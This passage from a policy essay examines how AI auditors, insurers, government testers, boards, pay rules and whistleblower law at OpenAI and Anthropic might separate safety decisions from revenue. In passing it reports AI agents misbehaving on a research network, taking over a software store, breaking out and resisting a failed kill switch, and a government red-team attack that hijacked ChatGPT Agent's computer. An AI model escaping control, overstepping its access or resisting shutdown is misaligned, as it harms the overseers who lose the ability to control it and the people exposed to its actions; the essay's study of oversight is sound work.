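A pooled fund would more directly address who chooses the auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund, managed by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the assessors. This proposal is the closest to the Gujarat experiment. It would still need repeat checks, and somebody would have to make developers cooperate with assessors they hadn't chosen.

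### Making insurers do the checking

The AI Frontiers essay proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative. An insurer would have to pay for the harm a developer caused, so it would lose money if it underestimated the risk, whereas an auditor who gives a bad company a good report may lose nothing for years. The insurer would therefore have a reason to inspect carefully and charge reckless developers more.

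But an insurer cares only about losses it would have to cover. Suppose a developer's model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and a new safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $50 million of harm a year on average. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion would save only $500,000 a year, and wouldn't insist on a safeguard that cost more than that. Insurance might therefore work better for break-ins and faulty products than for the catastrophes that frontier AI laws mainly address.

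An insurer also has little reason to tell the public what it finds. If it discovers a break-in that the victim hasn't noticed, reporting it could lead to a claim that the insurer would have to pay. The insurer would want the developer to fix the fault, but, like the developer, it might prefer to keep the incident quiet. Developers would also choose their insurers, and some might look for one that examined them less closely. A careless insurer would eventually lose money, but perhaps only after winning a lot of business.

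Insurers may not be able to judge the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says they can't see how their customers use AI or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. It adds that insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify customers' security, so insurers learned to price bad security but not to improve it. CSIS is mainly discussing businesses that use AI, and a few frontier developers would be easier to inspect than thousands of customers. But many insurers seem to want less exposure to AI. In January 2026, an industry body introduced new forms for excluding AI from policies, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*.

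People who recommend audits and insurance can also have a stake in them. Brundage runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Staff from the same company contributed to the paper by Brundage and colleagues, which calls insurers "natural principals for auditing services". The paper discloses its contributors' employers and doesn't recommend a particular way of paying auditors. AVERI also accepts donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. Brundage told Fortune that these donors "would love to see more accountability", but some may still own shares in the companies that AVERI wants audited.

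### Government testers

Government testers don't need a developer's money, and a more lenient client can't hire them away. They can also do very good work. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers first thought the weaknesses were harmless, but then found a way to combine them with an attack on the AI itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using.

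OpenAI gave the agency early access to that product under a voluntary agreement. An agency that relies on such agreements has some of METR's difficulty, because a developer that dislikes its findings can offer less access next time. Governments also usually publish little about their tests. The main exception is the UK AI Security Institute, which published figures on this summer's hacking tests.

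Money is another constraint. The UK institute is one of the best-funded bodies of its kind, but Brundage and colleagues put its budget at £66 million a year, which is less than OpenAI now takes in on an average day. A government that hopes its country's AI companies will bring jobs, tax revenue and military advantage may also be reluctant to find a reason to stop them, even if no official owns shares in them.

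### The White House Accord

The American government has so far asked developers to hire the auditors themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (xAI's parent company) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to another Reuters story, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

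This will bring auditors into companies that have had little outside scrutiny, sooner than any bill before Congress could. The deadline also makes it obvious if a company hasn't hired an auditor. But each company can choose an auditor it expects to get on with, and because the commitment is voluntary, an auditor who needs more access can't demand it. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. Until then, each developer can negotiate its own terms, and it would be useful to know whether those terms include a veto.

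## Can boards, pay rules and whistleblower protection separate safety decisions from revenue?

An outside auditor can warn that a model is dangerous, but someone inside the company still has to withhold it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given power over such decisions to people who are supposed to put the company's mission ahead of revenue. How far the public can rely on those people depends on who appointed them, whether they hold shares, which decisions they can block, and whether they have ever blocked one.

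### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, with a duty to make sure advanced AI benefits humanity. Its members chose their own successors, and its outside directors held no shares in the company. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with them.

Altman returned five days later after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many owned shares, and investors had been about to buy some of these at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman then left the board.

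The outside directors held no shares in OpenAI, but they couldn't run it without employees who did. Money may not have been the main reason the staff revolted, though. The board gave them very little explanation for dismissing Altman, and even Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter.

It is also unclear how much Altman's dismissal had to do with safety. *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) attributes it to worries about his leadership and communication with the board, particularly about AI safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to review the episode, blamed a loss of trust and concluded in March 2024 that the decision hadn't arisen from concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information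 about the company's safety processes. Courthouse News reports that former directors said they had raised concerns about those processes, in video depositions played at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. These accounts can be partly reconciled, because a board needs to be able to trust what the chief executive tells it in order to oversee safety.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

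OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as one of the four directors leading it (OpenAI, 2024). He left the committee that September. The present arrangement dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, set conditions before agreeing not to object to the change.

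Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the OpenAI foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. When those directors decide a safety or security issue, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can order changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers.

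The rule that directors consider only the mission forbids them from weighing the interest that creates the conflict. But nobody can check what a director was thinking, and OpenAI hasn't said publicly which decisions count as safety issues. For example, keeping GPT-4o on sale after Altman had said it was harming some users could count as a safety decision or an ordinary product decision.

The foundation also has a large financial stake in OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, put its value at close to $200 billion. A one per cent fall in OpenAI's value would leave the foundation with about $2 billion less to give away. The directors are supposed to ignore this when they decide whether a model is safe.

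Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. The campaign counted ten directors, and Kolter was the only one not on both boards. It found that six had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and two directors appointed in July run Nubank and BNY, both large OpenAI customers. These ties are weaker than owning shares, and a bank that relies on OpenAI's models has good reason to want them safe. But the company's board decides for itself whether a tie compromises a director's independence, and the agreement with California doesn't stop directors from owning shares.

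The Delaware Department of Justice gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors who weren't on the company's board (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). In September 2026, the month before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

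This appointment probably made the committee more willing to say no. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and asked the public to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. But the government will get less help from Christiano, who also advises the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and will now stay out of all its model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI.

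Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He said nobody had resisted. His testimony is better evidence of the committee's power than anything in its formal terms, although the public doesn't know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee.

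It is less clear that the committee hears about problems early enough. There is no public evidence that anyone told it in June that agents were misbehaving on OpenAI's research network. Not For Private Gain also found no sign that the committee's part-time members had their own staff to help oversee the company. When asked about research staff at the trial, Taylor called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company "ensures safety". Critics may be reading too much into that remark, given the question.

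The committee also has less power over OpenAI's rules than over its releases. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework puts the legal department in charge of updates. OpenAI presents the important ones to the committee "for oversight", but the framework does not require the committee to approve them.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its directors must consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide a safety issue, which OpenAI's directors may not do. According to Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they must balance those interests against its purpose of developing AI responsibly and the interests of people the company affects.

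Anthropic relies more on who chooses the directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of them through a special share that pays no dividends. This was meant to commit the company to safety while still letting investors make a profit, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). There are meant to be five trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic intends them to have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so no investor can vote them out directly.

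The trustees can't block a model themselves, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't dismiss the chief executive either. They would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them, which would be a slow way to stop the imminent release of a dangerous model. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reports that the board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic's promise of financial disinterest covers the trustees, but not necessarily the directors they elect.

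Controlling most of the board seats also doesn't guarantee a majority of the votes. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) worked out who held the company's seven board seats in early October, before it listed its shares. The trust had filled three of its four seats. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and an investors' representative. If the board had split three against three, Dario Amodei would have had the casting vote. The trust could have changed this at any time by filling its empty seat.

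Shareholders may be able to overrule the trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. Since the listing, the seven co-founders have held 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the people with the most say have given up some of their personal stake. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

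The trust has elected directors, but it is not known to have removed one or tried to stop a release. Its influence may be private, or Anthropic's managers may never have proposed anything the trustees opposed. Kolter's testimony gives outsiders somewhat more evidence about OpenAI's committee.

In its filing, Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this reduces the value of their shares in the near term. This warning would help the company defend itself if it paused a model and shareholders sued, but it only allows Anthropic to be cautious and doesn't require it. Anthropic also says it can't assure investors that it will achieve its purpose. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) mentions this disclaimer alongside the filing's 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose". Under Delaware law, only shareholders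 can sue directors for failing to balance a public benefit corporation's interests properly, so someone harmed by a model would have to rely on other laws.

### Risk officers at banks

Banks have had a similar problem for much longer, because a trader who takes a large risk earns money for the bank until the risk goes wrong. Many banks employ a chief risk officer to restrain the traders. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, 2013) tested whether this helps, using about 70 large American bank holding companies.

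The researchers gave each bank a score for the strength and independence of its risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and earned a lot relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board committee responsible for risk met often and included an independent director with banking experience. They then looked at how the banks' shares did on their worst trading days, how many of their loans went bad, and how profitable they were.

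Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had smaller extreme losses, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower extreme risk and higher profits in the next. If strong risk officers caused these results, they reduced risk without reducing profits.

The main doubt is that banks that appoint powerful risk officers may already be cautious. If so, giving a reckless bank the same officer might change little, because its chief executive would ignore them. Using the previous year's score helps rule out good results having led banks to strengthen their controls, but not a lasting difference in culture. A bank might also appoint a powerful risk officer because it knows it is in trouble, which would make such officers look less effective than they are.

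For AI developers, the study is better evidence about how much status a head of safety should have than about whether they should own shares. It counted high pay for risk officers in a bank's favor, and it didn't test whether officers without shares made better decisions. It suggests asking how senior a developer's head of safety is, and whether the board committee meets often enough to learn about a problem like the one in June before it grows. But banks have decades of data on bad loans, while an AI safety team has to judge models that may behave differently in tests than in use.

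### Pay and shares

No frontier developer appears to publish a rule that limits how many shares its safety decision-makers can hold or separates their pay from the share price. European Union law has a similar rule for banks, which must pay risk and compliance staff for meeting their own objectives, regardless of the results of the business they oversee. Anthropic excludes outside evaluators who own its shares, but the senior staff who make its safety decisions hold a great many shares themselves. In 2024 it chose Jared Kaplan to oversee its safety framework. He is a co-founder whose stake was worth about $20 billion at this year's offer price.

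Suppose a head of safety holds $44 million in shares, about the average for an Anthropic employee, and expects that delaying a model would lower the share price by 2%. The delay would cost them $880,000 on paper. If the company had paid them in shares of a diversified fund instead, the delay would cost them almost nothing. A cheaper option would be to require them to keep their company shares for, say, five years after each decision. A brief fall in the price would then matter less to them, and a disaster would matter more, but only if it became public within those five years.

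Either rule would make it harder to hire good people. A safety researcher who had to give up their shares would see colleagues on other teams become far richer, and might move to one of those teams. Someone with no stake in the company could also be too cautious, because a dangerous release could ruin their career while a needless delay wouldn't hurt them. Removing the shares also wouldn't remove loyalty to an employer, and that loyalty biased agents in the company-valuation experiments even when they earned a flat fee. An easier first step would be to require the consent of at least one person without shares before the developer releases a model or closes the investigation of a serious incident.

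### Who exposes fraud

If the people in charge make a bad decision, their staff may be the only others who know. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%.

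In 82% of the cases in which the whistleblowing employee's name was known, the employee said that the company had responded by firing them, pushing them into leaving or significantly changing their duties. The risk of such treatment gives employees good reason to stay silent.

Financial rewards can make people more willing to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the American government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. This matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. In one study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards weren't available. The rewards may not explain the whole gap, because healthcare workers may also have better access to evidence. The figures also exclude frauds that nobody exposed.

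A reward like this would be too small under today's AI laws. A 30% share of California's $1 million maximum penalty would be $300,000, less than the average Anthropic employee loses if the share price falls by 1%. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million. That could be far more, but it applies only if a company has broken securities law, for example by misleading investors.

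### Speaking up at OpenAI

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. They also couldn't mention the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and believed that this had meant giving up shares worth about 85% of the family's wealth.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause that allowed this. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Within days OpenAI withdrew the threat and released most former employees from their promises. Even if OpenAI never used the clause, it could have silenced departing employees, who couldn't be sure they would keep their shares if they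 spoke out.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) is much better. It covers contractors as well as employees, bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, and lets staff report anonymously. Staff can also go to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling the company first.

But the policy treats safety concerns less formally than misconduct. If an employee alleges fraud or an intentional breach of safety policy, an investigator gathers documents and interviews people, and the employee should normally get an update within 30 days. If the employee thinks a model is unsafe, the compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. The team can take the concern to the safety committee or conclude that the appropriate people have already considered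 it. An employee who worried about the hacking test in June could have received that answer.

OpenAI's reason is that colleagues often disagree about safety in good faith and need a lot of background to settle the question. This is fair, and an inquiry into every disagreement would soon discourage people from disagreeing. But the policy still lets the company's own staff decide whether the committee hears about a problem. Even with the policy in place, employees complained to Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the German wiki.

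David Robinson, OpenAI's safety transparency lead, left in 2026 after more than three years and called the company's safety culture broken in an essay for The Atlantic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he accused OpenAI of fixing problems only after they emerge. He cited the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He wanted AI developers to learn from nuclear engineers and aviation experts, who build in several layers of protection because any one of them may fail.

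The pauses of August and September 2026 fit this criticism, because both followed a break-out. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra fits it less well, because the company acted on test results before releasing the model. Robinson blamed overconfidence and a habit of learning by trial and error, which a company could have without caring much about revenue. He thought he should have stayed to fight for change, but found it almost impossible because the company moved so fast. That is one person's judgement, but it suggests a good complaints procedure may not be enough when the disagreement is about how the whole company works.

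### What the law protects

California's SB 53 gives some employees legal protection, so they don't have to rely on a company's promise. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

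SB 53's whistleblower protections have large gaps. They cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintained the software store that OpenAI's agents took over might not qualify. Contractors don't qualify. An ordinary break-in at another company may be too minor to count as a catastrophic risk. Older Californian law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal. SB 53 also doesn't protect people who talk to journalists, although journalists exposed the wiki incident. According to the appendix to OpenAI's policy, EU law may protect people who go public if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

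The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports of security weaknesses and of dangers that a developer had failed to address, even if no catastrophe was expected. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court, and could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay. Employers couldn't make staff sign these rights away. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse if it isn't passed by 3 January 2027.

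### Trade secrets and false alarms

OpenAI's policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct. A leak can reveal an unrepaired security flaw to criminals or a trade secret to a competitor. These dangers are a much better reason to send reports to a regulator that can keep secrets than to keep them inside the company. American law already protects people who give trade secrets to the government in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law. Congress could extend this protection to people who report serious dangers that are still legal.

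Employees will also be wrong fairly often, because they may see one alarming log and not the tests that explain it. Suppose 2% of a company's 5,300 employees each report a safety concern in a year, and nine in ten reports are mistaken. About 11 of the 106 reports would be right. Spending two days checking each report would take 212 working days, or roughly one full-time job. A false alarm does serious harm only if it halts a release or reaches the public before anyone has checked it. Employees have less reason to go to the press if they trust someone else to check their concerns.
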